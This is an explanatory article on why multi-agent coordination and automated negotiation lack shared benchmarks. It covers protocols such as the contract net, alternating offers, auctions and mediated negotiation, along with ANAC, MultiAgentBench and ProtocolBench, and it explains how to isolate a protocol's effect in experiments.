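# Why multi-agent coordination lacks standard benchmarks, and how to compare negotiation protocols fairly

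## Agents, protocols, strategies and test problems

Multi-agent coordination is the study of how independent computer programs reach joint decisions, such as who should carry out a task, how to share a resource or what terms a contract should contain. Automated negotiation is the part of the field in which programs act for parties with conflicting interests, such as a buyer's software haggling with a supplier's. Researchers have worked on these problems since at least 1980 and have produced many procedures. Many of the programs now run on large language models.

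Anyone building a system of negotiating agents has to choose a protocol. *From Problems to Protocols* (Marsa-Maestre, Klein and colleagues, 2014) argues that no protocol is best for every problem. Protocols that work quickly and well for a few independent issues do badly when there are many issues and the value of one depends on the choice made for another. Some protocols are fast but produce mediocre agreements, while others produce better agreements more slowly. Builders therefore have to compare protocols on problems that resemble their own. They need fixed definitions to do this, because authors in this field often use the same word for different things.

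### The basic terms

An *agent* is a program that makes its own choices in pursuit of a goal or preference. This is close to the definition used in the survey *Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems and Applications* (Fioretto, Pontelli and Yeoh, 2016). The definition covers both a short script with a fixed rule for making concessions and a language model with a page of instructions.

A *protocol* is the set of rules for who may send what and when, and for what counts as an agreement. *Multilateral Mediated Negotiation Protocols with Feedback*, by Aydoğan, Hindriks and Jonker, similarly describes it as determining how the participants interact, which actions are valid and when the negotiation ends. Protocols differ on what counts as an agreement. Most protocols for three or more parties require everyone's consent, but *MOPaC* (2022) describes one that lets a subset of the parties close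 a deal among themselves. The same offers and answers could therefore end in a contract under one protocol and in failure under another.

Software engineers also use "protocol" for standards that carry messages between programs. Two are now common in systems built on language models. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets one agent find another and delegate work to it. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) points out that these standards cover transport and discovery but contain nothing to make a negotiation efficient or hard to manipulate. A team that adopts A2A still has to choose a negotiation protocol.

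A *strategy* is how one agent chooses among the moves that the protocol allows. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, write it as a function that takes the negotiation history so far and returns an offer, an acceptance or a decision to walk away. An agent with a "Boulware" strategy concedes as slowly as possible until the deadline is close, while a "Conceder" gives ground early. Strategies do not transfer freely between protocols. Holding out until the last minute makes sense only when there are successive rounds and a deadline, so it does not work with a single sealed bid.

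The *domain* of a negotiation is the set of possible agreements, or contracts. It is defined by the issues, such as price and delivery date, and the values each issue can take. A contract assigns one value to every issue, so the number of contracts grows quickly as issues are added. Ten issues with ten values each give ten billion contracts.

A *scenario* is a domain together with the preferences of the agents who negotiate over it. *Utility* expresses those preferences as a number, usually between 0 and 1, that says how much an agent values an outcome. The most common form in the negotiation literature is additive:

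u = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

Here e is the agent's rating of the value chosen for an issue, w is the weight of that issue, and the weights sum to 1. A buyer that gives price a weight of 0.6 and delivery 0.4, and that rates the proposed price at 0.5 and the proposed date at 1, has a utility of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. The formula cannot represent issues that affect each other. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues use the example of a stereo system, where the value of a tuner depends on whether the speakers are compatible with it. Such utilities can have many separate peaks, so an agent may have to search even to find its own best contract.

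An agent's *reservation value* is the utility it receives if there is no agreement. An agent that considers only utility has no reason to accept an offer worth less than that.

Published papers use these terms more loosely than these definitions do. In their account of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly tournament, Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues first use "domain" to mean the issues and the preferences together, and later define a scenario to include the protocol as well. Readers told that two systems ran on "the same domain" should check whether the preferences were also the same.

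### An example with five contracts

Suppose a buyer and a supplier can sign one of five contracts, and both agents have a reservation value of 0.1. The last two columns of the table give the sum of the agents' utilities, usually called *social welfare*, and the *Nash product*, which multiplies their gains over their reservation values.

| Contract | Buyer's utility | Supplier's utility | Sum | Nash product |
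|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.09 |

Both agents would gain by moving from E to B or C. The other four contracts make up the *Pareto frontier*, the agreements that cannot be improved for one agent without making another worse off. B has the highest sum and the highest Nash product (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30), but the buyer prefers A and the supplier prefers D. Both agents would rather have any of the five contracts than no deal.

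### Four families of protocol

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) presents a procedure for assigning tasks in a network of computers and illustrates it with a simulated sensor network that tracks vehicles. Node 25, which has processing power but no sensors, announces a signal-collection task. The announcement specifies which nodes should respond (only those with a sensor in area A), what a bid must contain and when bidding closes. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and node 25 awards it a contract that names two of them.

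In this exchange, node 25 is the manager and node 42 is the contractor, but these are only roles. A contractor can also become a manager by splitting its task and announcing the parts. Selection is mutual, since each sensor node compares the announcements it has received and bids to the nearest manager.

Versions of the contract net differ in ways that affect measurement, so two systems that both run it can send different numbers of messages for the same task. Smith chose not to notify losing bidders, in order to save messages. Under the later contract net standard from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA, 2002), the manager sends every bidder an acceptance or a rejection. A companion standard allows further rounds in which the manager revises the call and invites new bids.

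In **alternating offers**, two agents take turns, and each can accept the current offer, replace it with another or walk away. In the five-contract example, the buyer could propose A, the supplier could counter with D, and the buyer could then propose B, which the supplier accepts. If either had walked away, each would have received 0.1.

Economists have long studied this protocol. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who alternate proposals for dividing a pie and who each bear a fixed cost for every period of bargaining. If the first player's cost is lower, the only division supported by a perfect equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player would gain by departing at any stage) gives that player the whole pie. The players' costs can therefore determine who gets everything even when the rules stay the same.

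Designing a protocol for more than two agents requires extra decisions about the rules, and *Evaluating Multiparty Multilateral Turn-Taking Negotiation Protocols* (Festen, 2018) treats the possible variants as a design space. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) fully specifies the most widely used variant, the Stacked Alternating Offers Protocol (SAOP), in which each new offer overrides the previous one. In the paper's three-agent example, the first agent makes an offer, the second rejects it by making another, and the third and then the first accept the second agent's offer, which becomes the agreement. The paper also specifies the Alternating Multiple Offers Protocol (AMOP), in which all agents make an offer and then vote on every offer in turn. AMOP agents learn more about what the others would accept, but they must communicate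 more and cannot walk away.

**Auctions.** An auction fixes in advance how bids determine the winner and the price. Suppose a buyer needs one delivery and three suppliers submit sealed prices of 80, 90 and 100. Under a second-price rule, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest price, 90. A supplier whose true cost is 80 does best by bidding 80. If it bids 95, it loses a job that would have earned it 10. If it bids 70, it still receives 90, but if a rival had bid 75, it would have won at a loss. Economists call such a rule strategy-proof, because honest bidding is a best choice whatever the others do. The contract net also collects bids, but the manager can rank them by any criterion that suits the task, so it doesn't guarantee that honest bidding is a best choice.

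**Mediated negotiation over a single text.** A mediator, which may be a very simple program, holds one draft contract, proposes changes to it and keeps a change only if every party votes for it. The parties make no offers to each other. Suppose the first draft is E. The mediator proposes B, which both agents prefer, so B becomes the draft. It then proposes C and D, which the buyer votes down, and A, which the supplier votes down. B remains the draft, and neither agent has had to reveal a utility.

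The starting draft can matter a great deal, though. If the mediator begins with A, every change makes the buyer worse off, and a buyer that votes only for improvements will block them all. *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) developed protocols for contracts with many interdependent issues because earlier research had dealt almost exclusively with one or a few independent issues. With so many possible contracts, no agent can list them from best to worst and work its way down, so improving a common draft step by step becomes more attractive.

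### When the agents share one objective

Some coordination problems involve no conflict of interest. In a *distributed constraint optimization problem* (DCOP) the agents each set their own variables to minimize a shared total cost. Fioretto and colleagues define a DCOP by five elements: a set of agents, a set of variables, a finite set of values for each variable, a set of cost functions, and a rule that assigns each variable to one agent. (DCOP papers call a variable's set of values its "domain", which is a narrower use of the word than the one above.) Each cost function depends on some of the variables, and a solution is a choice of values that minimizes the sum

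F = f₁ + f₂ + … + fₖ

In a small example, two sensors can each watch the north road or the south road. Watching the same road costs 10, and watching south adds a cost of 2 for the first sensor and 3 for the second. The best assignment sends the first sensor south and the second north, for a total of 2. The first sensor could avoid its own cost by watching north, but that would raise the total to at least 3, and in a DCOP only the total counts. Likewise, if both agents in the five-contract example wanted the highest sum, both would want B and neither would have to concede.

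Finding the best assignment is difficult because each agent usually knows only the cost functions that involve its own variables, and can communicate only with the agents that share those functions. The problem is also NP-hard, so every known method of solving it can take a very long time in the worst case. Complete algorithms guarantee the best assignment, while incomplete ones give up that guarantee to finish sooner.

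Synchronous Branch-and-Bound is one of the simpler complete algorithms. Its agents pass a partial assignment along in a fixed order. The first sensor tries north and passes that choice to the second, which finds totals of 10 and 3, so the best total so far is 3. The first then tries south, which gives a partial total of 2, and the second completes the assignment with north, keeping the total at 2. The second can discard south without further search because choosing it would push the total above the best one found.

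A distributed constraint optimization (DCOP) algorithm specifies both the messages and the choices of each agent, so it defines protocol and strategy together. Comparisons of DCOP algorithms therefore concern speed, communication and distance from the optimum. Exploitation of one agent by another, a central worry in negotiation, is not an issue while all agents are fully cooperative.

### What a measured result belongs to

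In negotiation, protocol and strategy are separate choices, and the outcome depends on both. MiCRO, the strategy that Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues study, is simple enough to follow by hand. The agent ranks all contracts from best to worst for itself. It offers the next contract on its list if the opponent has made at least as many different offers as the agent has. Otherwise, it repeats an earlier offer. It accepts any offer at least as good for itself as the worst one it is currently willing to make.

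If both sides of the five-contract example use this strategy under alternating offers and the buyer opens, the offers are A, D, B, C, and the buyer accepts C, which has a sum of 1.2. If the supplier opens, the offers are D, A, C, B, and the supplier accepts B, which has a sum of 1.3. If the buyer opens against a supplier that instead takes anything above its reservation value, the supplier accepts A at once, for a sum of 1.1. The same protocol on the same scenario therefore produces three different agreements. The single-text procedure gave 1.3 from one starting draft and 1.1 from the other, so alternating offers could come out ahead of it, level with it or behind it, depending on which of these runs an experimenter chose.

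Real agents show the same dependence. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two language models in an auction where honest bidding is the best choice, with 30 trials for each model. One bid its exact valuation every time. The other usually came close but bid its exact valuation in only one of its 30 trials. The item went to the right bidder in every trial, so a report on efficiency alone would have missed the difference. Proving that honest bidding is the best choice in such an auction does not guarantee that a particular model will bid honestly.

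Time and computation can also decide the result of a comparison. Aydoğan and colleagues compared SAOP with AMOP on ten three-party scenarios, giving every agent the same Conceder strategy so that differences in strategy would not affect the results. SAOP produced a higher average sum of utilities in all ten, by margins of 0.06 to 0.35 out of a possible 3. But each negotiation had a three-minute clock deadline, and because voting takes time, agents completed about 15,000 rounds under SAOP and 3,000 under AMOP. A Conceder also lowers its target as time passes, so AMOP agents may have been willing to accept less after each vote. The researchers raise both explanations and leave a test with equal numbers of rounds to future work.

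A measured result therefore applies to a combination of protocol, strategies, scenario and budget, not to the protocol alone. The experiment showed that SAOP did better than AMOP with Conceder agents, on those ten scenarios, within three minutes. It would take another experiment to find out whether SAOP would still do better with other agents or a limit on rounds.

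## Why no shared benchmark has taken hold

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring the results. If researchers had tested all negotiation protocols on the same benchmark, with the same agents and time limits, a reader could compare two protocols by looking up two papers. Coordination research has several benchmarks, but none that most of the field uses.

### A complaint that goes back to 1990

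On June 25, 1990, nearly forty researchers met at NASA's Ames Research Center to discuss how to compare designs for intelligent agents. Drummond, Kaelbling and Rosenschein (1991), in *Collected Notes from The Benchmarks and Metrics Workshop*, explain that new designs were multiplying and that it was often unclear how one was better than another. The participants listed 28 possible test tasks, from refurbishing the space shuttle to cleaning a teenager's room. The tasks could differ on nine attributes, only one of which was whether a task needed several interacting agents. The organisers reached no consensus and wrote that they had not expected one.

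Steve Hanks and Martha Pollack, who had attended, returned to the question with Paul Cohen in *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (AI Magazine, Vol. 14 No. 4, 1993). A test bed is an environment, usually simulated, in which experimenters can control the conditions an agent faces. Hanks doubted that results from very simple test beds would carry over to more capable agents.

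Two decades later, negotiation researchers made a similar complaint. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues wrote in 2014 that research groups tested their protocols on "idiosyncratic" scenarios, which differed in the number of agents, the number of possible contracts and how strongly the issues affected one another. Researchers also had no systematic list of the kinds of negotiation problem and no standard tool for telling which kind a real problem belonged to, so two groups would have had trouble checking whether their problems were comparable. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues built a scenario generator and a public repository in response.

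The same gap exists in distributed constraint optimization, where the agents share one objective. In a survey of the field, Fioretto and colleagues found that researchers generally evaluated new algorithms on "arbitrary benchmarks", some inherited from older work on constraint satisfaction and others loosely based on real problems. They also found no agreement on how to measure speed. Some researchers counted non-concurrent constraint checks (computation along the longest chain of dependent steps), while others used simulated running time or the number of message cycles. Fioretto and colleagues call for a common repository and suggest modeling it on the international planning competitions and CSPLib, a library of test problems for constraint solvers.

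The neighbouring field of automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, had already got further with shared tests. Howe and Dahlman (2002) report in *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* that researchers by then routinely ran several planners on a common set of problems. For many years the standard test had been Sussman's anomaly, a small puzzle about stacking blocks, until researchers tired of it and asked for more problems. The shared tests did not settle every dispute, because Howe and Dahlman identified eight unstated assumptions about problems, planners and measures behind many of these comparisons.

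### Comparing five systems by their features

Without common tests, a reviewer can still compare published descriptions. Briola and Mascardi did this in *Multi Agent Resource Allocation* for five systems whose agents negotiate over shared resources. They had built one of the five, FYPA, which assigns station tracks to trains for the Italian signalling company Ansaldo STS. This table gives some of the features they recorded.

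| System | Task | Software platform | Agent roles | Kinds of message | Does one agent compute the solution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FYPA | Assign station tracks to trains | JADE | 3 | 7 | No |
| MPCA | Prevent aircraft collisions | AGENTFLY | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| APR | Reroute aircraft around congestion | FACET | 1 | 2 | No |
| Waypoints | Prevent robot collisions | Cornell RoboCup | 1 | 3 | No |
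| SPAM | Share sensors that track targets | Farm | 2 | 4 | Yes |

This kind of comparison can rule systems out. Briola and Mascardi could not use SPAM for their trains because SPAM may stop tracking a target when the problem becomes too hard, but a train inside a station has to stand somewhere. They also judged that APR would work only for small groups, because its agents list all their possible choices and the list soon becomes too long. The tables show developers whether a system always terminates and whether its code is available.

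The tables cannot show which system finds the best allocation or finds it fastest. FYPA has the most kinds of message, but it does not necessarily send the most messages. Using data from Mestre and Pisa, Ansaldo's engineers found that FYPA could reassign all the trains in a large station in under two seconds, but nobody ran the other four systems on those stations. MPCA's designers compared it with a simpler method of their own, and SPAM's designers compared theirs with a greedy tracker and an optimal one. Briola and Mascardi also had to enter "unknown" six times in their tables on design and implementation. They concluded that each system addressed a very specific problem, although its designers could in principle have generalised it.

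### Documented and inferred causes

It is well documented that no protocol is best on every problem, which is a reason to distrust a single ranking. This is also the usual explanation for the lack of a shared benchmark, but it doesn't account for the lack of a common collection of problems, because researchers could use one to find out which protocol suits which problem. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues wanted to build their collection for that purpose.

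It is also well documented that results depend on the whole combination of protocol, strategies, scenario and budget, which makes a thorough benchmark very large. Suppose a team wants to compare five protocols for two agents, using ten strategies and twenty scenarios. If every strategy meets every strategy, itself included, in both roles, there are 100 pairings. The team must then run 5 × 100 × 20 = 10,000 negotiations, without repeats. At three minutes each, these take 500 hours on a single machine. This also assumes that every strategy works under every protocol, which is often false. The size of the task may have discouraged people from building such a benchmark, but this is an inference.

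Users also have different priorities. MPCA found better routes than the simpler method, but it needed much more computation and sent its messages in bursts, so an operator with little bandwidth might sensibly choose the simpler one. Fioretto and colleagues discuss a variant of the DCOP for agents that must not reveal their costs to each other, and a score for solution quality alone would not reflect whether those costs stayed private. These trade-offs may have prevented a shared benchmark, but that is a fairly weak inference, because a benchmark can report quality, speed and disclosure separately and let users decide how to weight them.

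There is better evidence that incompatible software is an obstacle. The five systems in Briola and Mascardi's comparison ran on five platforms. Fioretto and colleagues compared three DCOP simulators and found that DisChoco supports only asynchronous agents, FRODO does not simulate lost or delayed messages, and AgentZero limits each agent to one variable. All three concentrate on the classical form of the problem, in which nothing changes while the agents are working. Most algorithms written outside these simulators use their own format for describing a problem, which Fioretto and colleagues say makes experimental comparison inconvenient.

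Translating a problem from one format to another can also change how hard it is. Most DCOP algorithms assume that each agent controls exactly one variable. If an agent controls four variables with ten values each, a researcher can either merge them into a single variable with 10,000 values or split the agent into four pretend agents, which must then send each other messages that the real agent would never need. Two teams that start from the same problem but choose differently could report very different amounts of computation and communication. Constraint programming has largely avoided the format problem through MiniZinc, a shared modelling language also adopted outside the field.

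Another possible cause is that researchers may get little credit for maintaining a shared benchmark. The agenda of the 1990 workshop included the questions of who would pay for a common robot platform and who would manage its distribution. In a paper in the workshop's published notes, David Hart and Paul Cohen offered other laboratories Phoenix, their simulator of forest fires in Yellowstone National Park, along with its documentation and source code. They had used it for more than two thousand fire-fighting episodes. But Phoenix ran on one manufacturer's workstations, the TI Explorer and MicroExplorer, so keeping it in use would eventually have meant moving it to other machines. This example shows that upkeep takes work, but not how universities or journals reward that work, so the point about credit is an inference.

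### ANAC and GENIUS

Negotiation researchers do have one long-running common test, the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Its organisers explain that papers on two-party negotiation used to present their own methods and claim improvements based on a few example domains. To address this, they built GENIUS, a program that made a yearly competition possible from 2010. ANAC had run thirteen times by 2022, which suggests that researchers can keep a shared test going when it is tied to a regular event.

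A GENIUS user chooses the agents, a preference profile for each, a domain and a protocol. The program then runs a single negotiation or a tournament and reports the utilities the agents achieved. It also stores agents, domains and profiles from earlier work, so a researcher can run a new agent against old ones.

In the original competition, two agents made alternating offers without seeing each other's preferences. Each agent had three minutes of its own in 2010, and from 2011 the two shared a single three-minute period. The organisers chose a clock over a fixed number of rounds so that an agent could not know how long its opponent would think or how many offers there would be time for. Almost every negotiation in 2010 used all the available time, so the next year the organisers introduced discount factors, which reduce the value of an agreement the longer the agents take to reach it.

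The GENIUS leagues have two main rankings, one by the average utility agents achieved for themselves and the other by the average sum of their own and their opponents' utilities. Both depend on who else enters. In the earlier five-contract example, a buyer that uses the MiCRO strategy and makes the first offer gets 0.9 from a supplier that accepts anything above its reservation value, but only 0.5 from a supplier that also uses MiCRO. The buyer therefore averages 0.7 against one opponent of each kind and 0.6 if three of its four opponents use MiCRO, even though its own strategy is the same in both cases.

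ANAC ranks strategies because all the agents in a tournament use the same protocol. Its results can show that one agent bargains better than another under alternating offers, but not whether both would have done better with a mediator. Comparing leagues doesn't solve this problem. The 2017 leagues covered negotiation among several software agents in GENIUS, the board game Diplomacy on the BANDANA platform, and negotiation with humans on the IAGO platform. They differed in their problems, opponents and software as well as their negotiation rules.

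The test has also changed from year to year. The organisers added private reservation values in 2012, interdependent issues and very large domains in 2014, and negotiations between more than two parties in 2015. By 2019, agents in the main league had to learn their own user's preferences while negotiating. The organisers explain that improvements on simple two-party problems had shrunk within a few years, so the community wanted new challenges. The changes helped keep the competition interesting, but the winners of 2012 and 2015 took different tests, so a researcher who wants to compare them has to run them again under common conditions.

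### Benchmarks for language-model agents

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test for agents built on large language models, with six kinds of task. In four of them, agents with a shared goal write a research proposal, build structures in the game Minecraft, diagnose database errors or develop software. Each of these four has 100 test cases. In the other two, agents with conflicting goals play Werewolf, a party game in which some players conceal their identity, or bargain over shared resources.

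The accompanying software, MARBLE, can arrange the agents in four ways. In a *star*, one planner assigns work to all the others. In a *tree*, a chief planner directs subordinate planners. In a *chain*, each agent passes its decision to the next. In a *graph*, agents communicate directly with those they are connected to. Zhu and colleagues call these arrangements, or topologies, "coordination protocols", but they specify only who communicates with whom, not what moves the agents may make or what counts as an agreement.

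One of the benchmark's measures uses milestones. A language model monitors the run, decides which milestones the team has reached and records which agents contributed to each one. If there are N agents and M milestones, and agent j contributes to nⱼ of them, the score is

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

Suppose three agents reach all four of their milestones. If one agent is responsible for each milestone, the score is 4/12, or 0.33. If all three agents contribute to every milestone, the score is 12/12, or 1. A team that divides its work can therefore score much lower than one that shares every task, even though both finish the job. With one contributor per milestone, the highest possible score also falls as the team grows. This makes the milestone score a poor basis for comparing topologies that differ in the number of agents or in how they share work.

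Zhu and colleagues report separate scores for the finished task and for coordination. Fixed rules determine the task score in Minecraft, Werewolf, database diagnosis and coding, while a language model applies a rubric in research and bargaining. The coordination score is the average of a language model's ratings of communication and planning, each on a five-point scale. The two scores can be far apart. In Minecraft, Llama-3.1-70B scored 75 for coordination and 0.21 for the task. The researchers concluded that the underlying model's ability mattered more than coordination.

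Their main experiment compared five models, all released in 2024, and used the graph topology throughout. It therefore compared models, much as ANAC compares strategies. The researchers also compared the topologies, which is closer to comparing protocols, and found that the graph did best in the research scenario. However, a result from one scenario does not show that the graph is best in general.

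Many papers on language-model teams report gains on benchmarks made for single agents. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found this repeatedly in an audit of 84 papers, benchmarks and industrial systems up to May 4, 2026. Zhang looked for four kinds of measurement: task success, time saved by working in parallel, quality of collaboration, and coordination overhead. Most of the benchmarks measured only task success. MultiAgentBench covered some of the other kinds, but no open benchmark in the collection covered all four. Zhang selected the collection by hand and warns against treating its counts as estimates for the whole field.

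When only success is measured, extra computation can look like coordination. Suppose one agent solves a problem 20% of the time. If ten such agents work independently, without exchanging messages, and a checker can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A paper that compared this group with one agent could report a large gain from a "multi-agent system" without having tested any way of working together.

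Zhang also found that papers on the same technical question used different tests. For example, C3, SHARP and M-GRPO are all methods for deciding which agent deserves credit for a team's success. C3 was tested on mathematics, SHARP on tasks that require software tools, and M-GRPO on long research questions, so nobody can tell from those results which method assigns credit best.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 7*, makes a similar criticism with an example from software development. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, language-model agents take on roles such as programmer and tester and write programs together. Meiklejohn reports an "executability" of 88% for ChatDev and 41% for MetaGPT, citing each system's own paper for its figure, and attributes the conflict to differences in tasks and scoring.

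If each team measured its own system on its own tasks, the 47-point gap between these percentages does not show that ChatDev is better. Both percentages may instead come from a single comparison in ChatDev's paper. The systems would then have been given the same tasks, but ChatDev's team would have run and scored its competitor's system. Before using the figures, readers need to know who ran each system, on which tasks, and whether "executability" meant the share of programs that ran or a rating of how well they ran.

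### The case against a single benchmark

Some researchers have argued that agreeing on one test would do harm. Paul Cohen and Adele Howe sent the 1990 workshop a short paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Enough*, which Drummond and colleagues included in their notes. Cohen and Howe feared that people who build systems to meet a benchmark would treat unexpected behaviour as a bug and remove it, when it might have suggested a new hypothesis. They wanted experiments to test claims about *why* a system behaves as it does, which requires measuring the suspected cause as well as the performance.

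A table of final scores for SAOP and AMOP would show that AMOP lost, but not whether it lost because of the time its agents spent voting.

In 1993 Hanks objected to the simplicity of experimental worlds, using Tileworld as his example. Tileworld is a simulated grid on which an agent pushes tiles into holes. Pollack and Ringuette had used it in *Introducing the Tileworld* to study how an agent should manage its own reasoning, and they hypothesized that the best approach would depend on the environment. In a passage quoted in Cohen's *Ecological Validity* (1995), Hanks pointed out that the agents he was discussing had at most four basic actions and received complete and perfect information without any effort. He argued that their planning method was feasible only because their world was so simple. He thought anyone using such an experiment had to argue that its lessons would still hold without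 the simplifications.

In 1990, David Chapman raised a different problem with simple worlds. Experimenters often add random noise to make a simulation more realistic, but real-world uncertainty has patterns that a sensible agent can use. Removing those patterns can make the task harder than the real one. Negotiation scenarios can have the same fault. Marsa-Maestre and colleagues note that an agent can usually predict that a seller wants a higher price and a buyer a lower one. If an experimenter draws all the preferences at random, an agent that relies on such knowledge gains nothing from it and may look worse than it would in a real market.

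These are good reasons not to judge every protocol by one test, but they don't rule out common methods. Chapman himself asked for a suite of benchmarks that varied in their difficulties and in the helpful features an agent could exploit. Cohen accepted that a well-controlled experiment could be irrelevant, but denied that this was inevitable. He thought the best protection was to start from a question that other researchers also wanted to answer. He also argued that complexity didn't justify giving up control, since psychologists run controlled experiments on people.

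Zhang proposes a similar approach for language-model agents. Benchmark designers would offer each task under several topologies, so that researchers could see how much of a gain came from how the agents were arranged. Experimenters would also publish a record of each run in a common format, including the agents' roles, their messages, the elapsed time and the tokens used. Other researchers could then calculate measures that the original team had not considered, without paying to rerun the system.

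A group that assigns trains to tracks and a group that negotiates supply contracts don't need to use the same problems. Each can still run the protocols it is considering on one set of problems, with the same agents and limits, and report the resources used to reach each agreement.

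## Isolating the protocol from the rest of the system

To isolate a protocol, an experimenter changes only the rules of interaction. But a new protocol often comes with new prompts and software, and sometimes new information, any of which can also change the results.

### Writing the claim down

Experimenters should first write down which protocol they expect to do better, on what measure and under which conditions. They should also write down what result would prove them wrong. "SAOP is better than AMOP" leaves all of this open. For the equal-rounds test that Aydoğan and colleagues left to future work, a claim might read:

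SAOP produces a higher average sum of utilities than AMOP on the same ten three-party scenarios, with Conceder agents and a limit of 3,000 rounds.

An equal or higher average for AMOP would refute the claim. Writing the claim down also shows what the experimenter still has to decide, in this case whether the Conceder agents will lower their targets based on elapsed time or the number of rounds.

Naming the refuting result in advance helps because most comparisons produce several measures. If SAOP loses on utility, its supporters can still point out that it sends fewer messages. That may be useful to know, but it is a different claim, made after seeing the data, so it needs its own experiment.

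### What to keep the same

| Factor | How it could pass for an effect of the protocol |
|---|---|
| Model, version and sampling settings | A stronger model can make weak rules look good |
| Prompts, apart from the rules themselves | One prompt may contain advice that the other lacks |
| Tools and data | Agents with a calculator may bargain better under any rules |
| Topology (who can contact whom) | A planner that checks everyone's work may account for the gain |
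| Workload | One protocol may get easier problems |
| Hardware and software versions | A slower machine delays every message |
| Rate limits and timeouts | A provider's cap on requests may set the pace |

Prompts must differ between protocols because the agents need to know the rules, but the experimenter can write one template and change only the passage that explains the rules and the available moves. The experimenter must decide separately how to handle strategies, since one that suits the first protocol may be useless under the second.

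Rate limits are easy to overlook. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) describes two language models whose negotiations ran at a pace set by one vendor's rate limit, so comparing clock times for that pair would have measured the limit rather than the protocol's speed.

Exchanging messages also gives an agent another chance to think. *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) separates this effect from that of the messages themselves with a control in which the receiving agent revises its answer without seeing any message. For each problem, the paper compares that answer with the one the agent gives after reading a message, then counts the answers that are right only with the message and those that are right only without it. If there were 12 of the first kind and 5 of the second, communication would have produced a net gain of 7 correct answers beyond any gain from thinking again.

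### What to leave alone

Some differences are part of the protocol, and an experimenter who removes them is no longer testing it. For example, one protocol may resend lost messages automatically while another leaves this to the application. A common layer that resends messages for both would hide a difference that users will encounter in practice. Translating every message into one short format would likewise hide how much longer a verbose protocol's messages are.

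The information a protocol needs is also part of the protocol. A sealed-bid auction cannot run without bids, and a mediator that calculates the best contract cannot run without the parties' utilities. Topology can be either part of the protocol or a nuisance factor. It is part of a mediated protocol, which needs every party to have a connection to the mediator, but it is a nuisance factor when two protocols could both run on the same network.

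### ProtocolBench: one workflow, four messaging standards

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2026) used these ideas to test four standards that carry messages between language-model agents: A2A; IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP); ANP, which gives agents verifiable identities and encrypts their messages from end to end; and Agora, in which messages refer to a written description of the routine they belong to. None of the four sets bargaining rules, so ProtocolBench cannot show whether alternating offers would beat an auction, but a team could use the same design to find out.

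The researchers wrote the agents' workflow once for each scenario and reused it with all four standards. A thin adapter connected the workflow to each standard's own software. They kept the model, prompts, sampling settings, server, workload and rate limits the same. They also replayed identical inputs through the adapters to check that the agents made the same plans and tool calls.

In the first of four scenarios, a planner and a small team answered questions about documents. In the second, a coordinator divided 1,000 questions among four workers. In the third, eight agents in a ring passed questions along while the experimenters shut down three of them every two minutes. The fourth tested medical conversations against attacks such as message interception.

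| Scenario and measure | ACP | A2A | ANP | Agora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document questions: average successes | 5.25 | 9.29 | 7.28 | 6.27 |
| Queue of 1,000 questions: minutes to finish | 40.28 | 40.45 | 47.38 | 54.97 |
| Agent failures: answer rate afterwards, as a share of the rate before | 92.41% | 98.85% | 86.96% | 81.29% |
| Security: protections present, out of five | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

No protocol came first in every test. In the queue test, the slowest took 36.5% longer than the fastest. ACP beat A2A by only about ten seconds in forty minutes, and the difference in their average response times was not statistically significant.

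Du and colleagues also report that the average response took 3.48 seconds longer under Agora than under ACP. This is the same finding as the 36.5% difference in completion time. Each worker handled about 250 questions, and at ACP's average of 9.66 seconds per response, 250 responses take about 40 minutes, which is ACP's completion time.

The cause of the gap is less clear. With four workers, Agora's adapter spent 4 milliseconds encoding and decoding each message and ACP's spent 0.13, so each question would need about 900 messages for the difference to add up to 3.48 seconds. The paper attributes the delay to work such as authentication and choosing a routine. However, the quickest response took 0.24 seconds under ANP and 6.88 under ACP. Extra protocol work cannot make the quickest response faster, so something else probably differed. Some requests may have failed early or returned very short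 answers.

The paper also gives conflicting accounts of retries. According to the main text, each standard kept its own retry and reconnection behaviour, as a fair test requires. According to an appendix, both were disabled and a shared layer handled recovery. All four standards recovered from the shutdowns in 8.00 to 8.05 seconds. A shared layer would explain such similar times, but they don't prove there was one. Anyone choosing a standard for its resilience should check the code first.

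Agora's five protections depended partly on strict security settings that the researchers chose for it, so another team's installation might have fewer. The researchers also repeated the queue test with GPT-4o and a Gemini model and found the same ranking. But the times they list run from about 0.1 to 4 milliseconds, which is far too short for a language model to answer a question and close to the adapter times. The repeated test therefore doesn't show whether the 36.5% gap would persist with another model.

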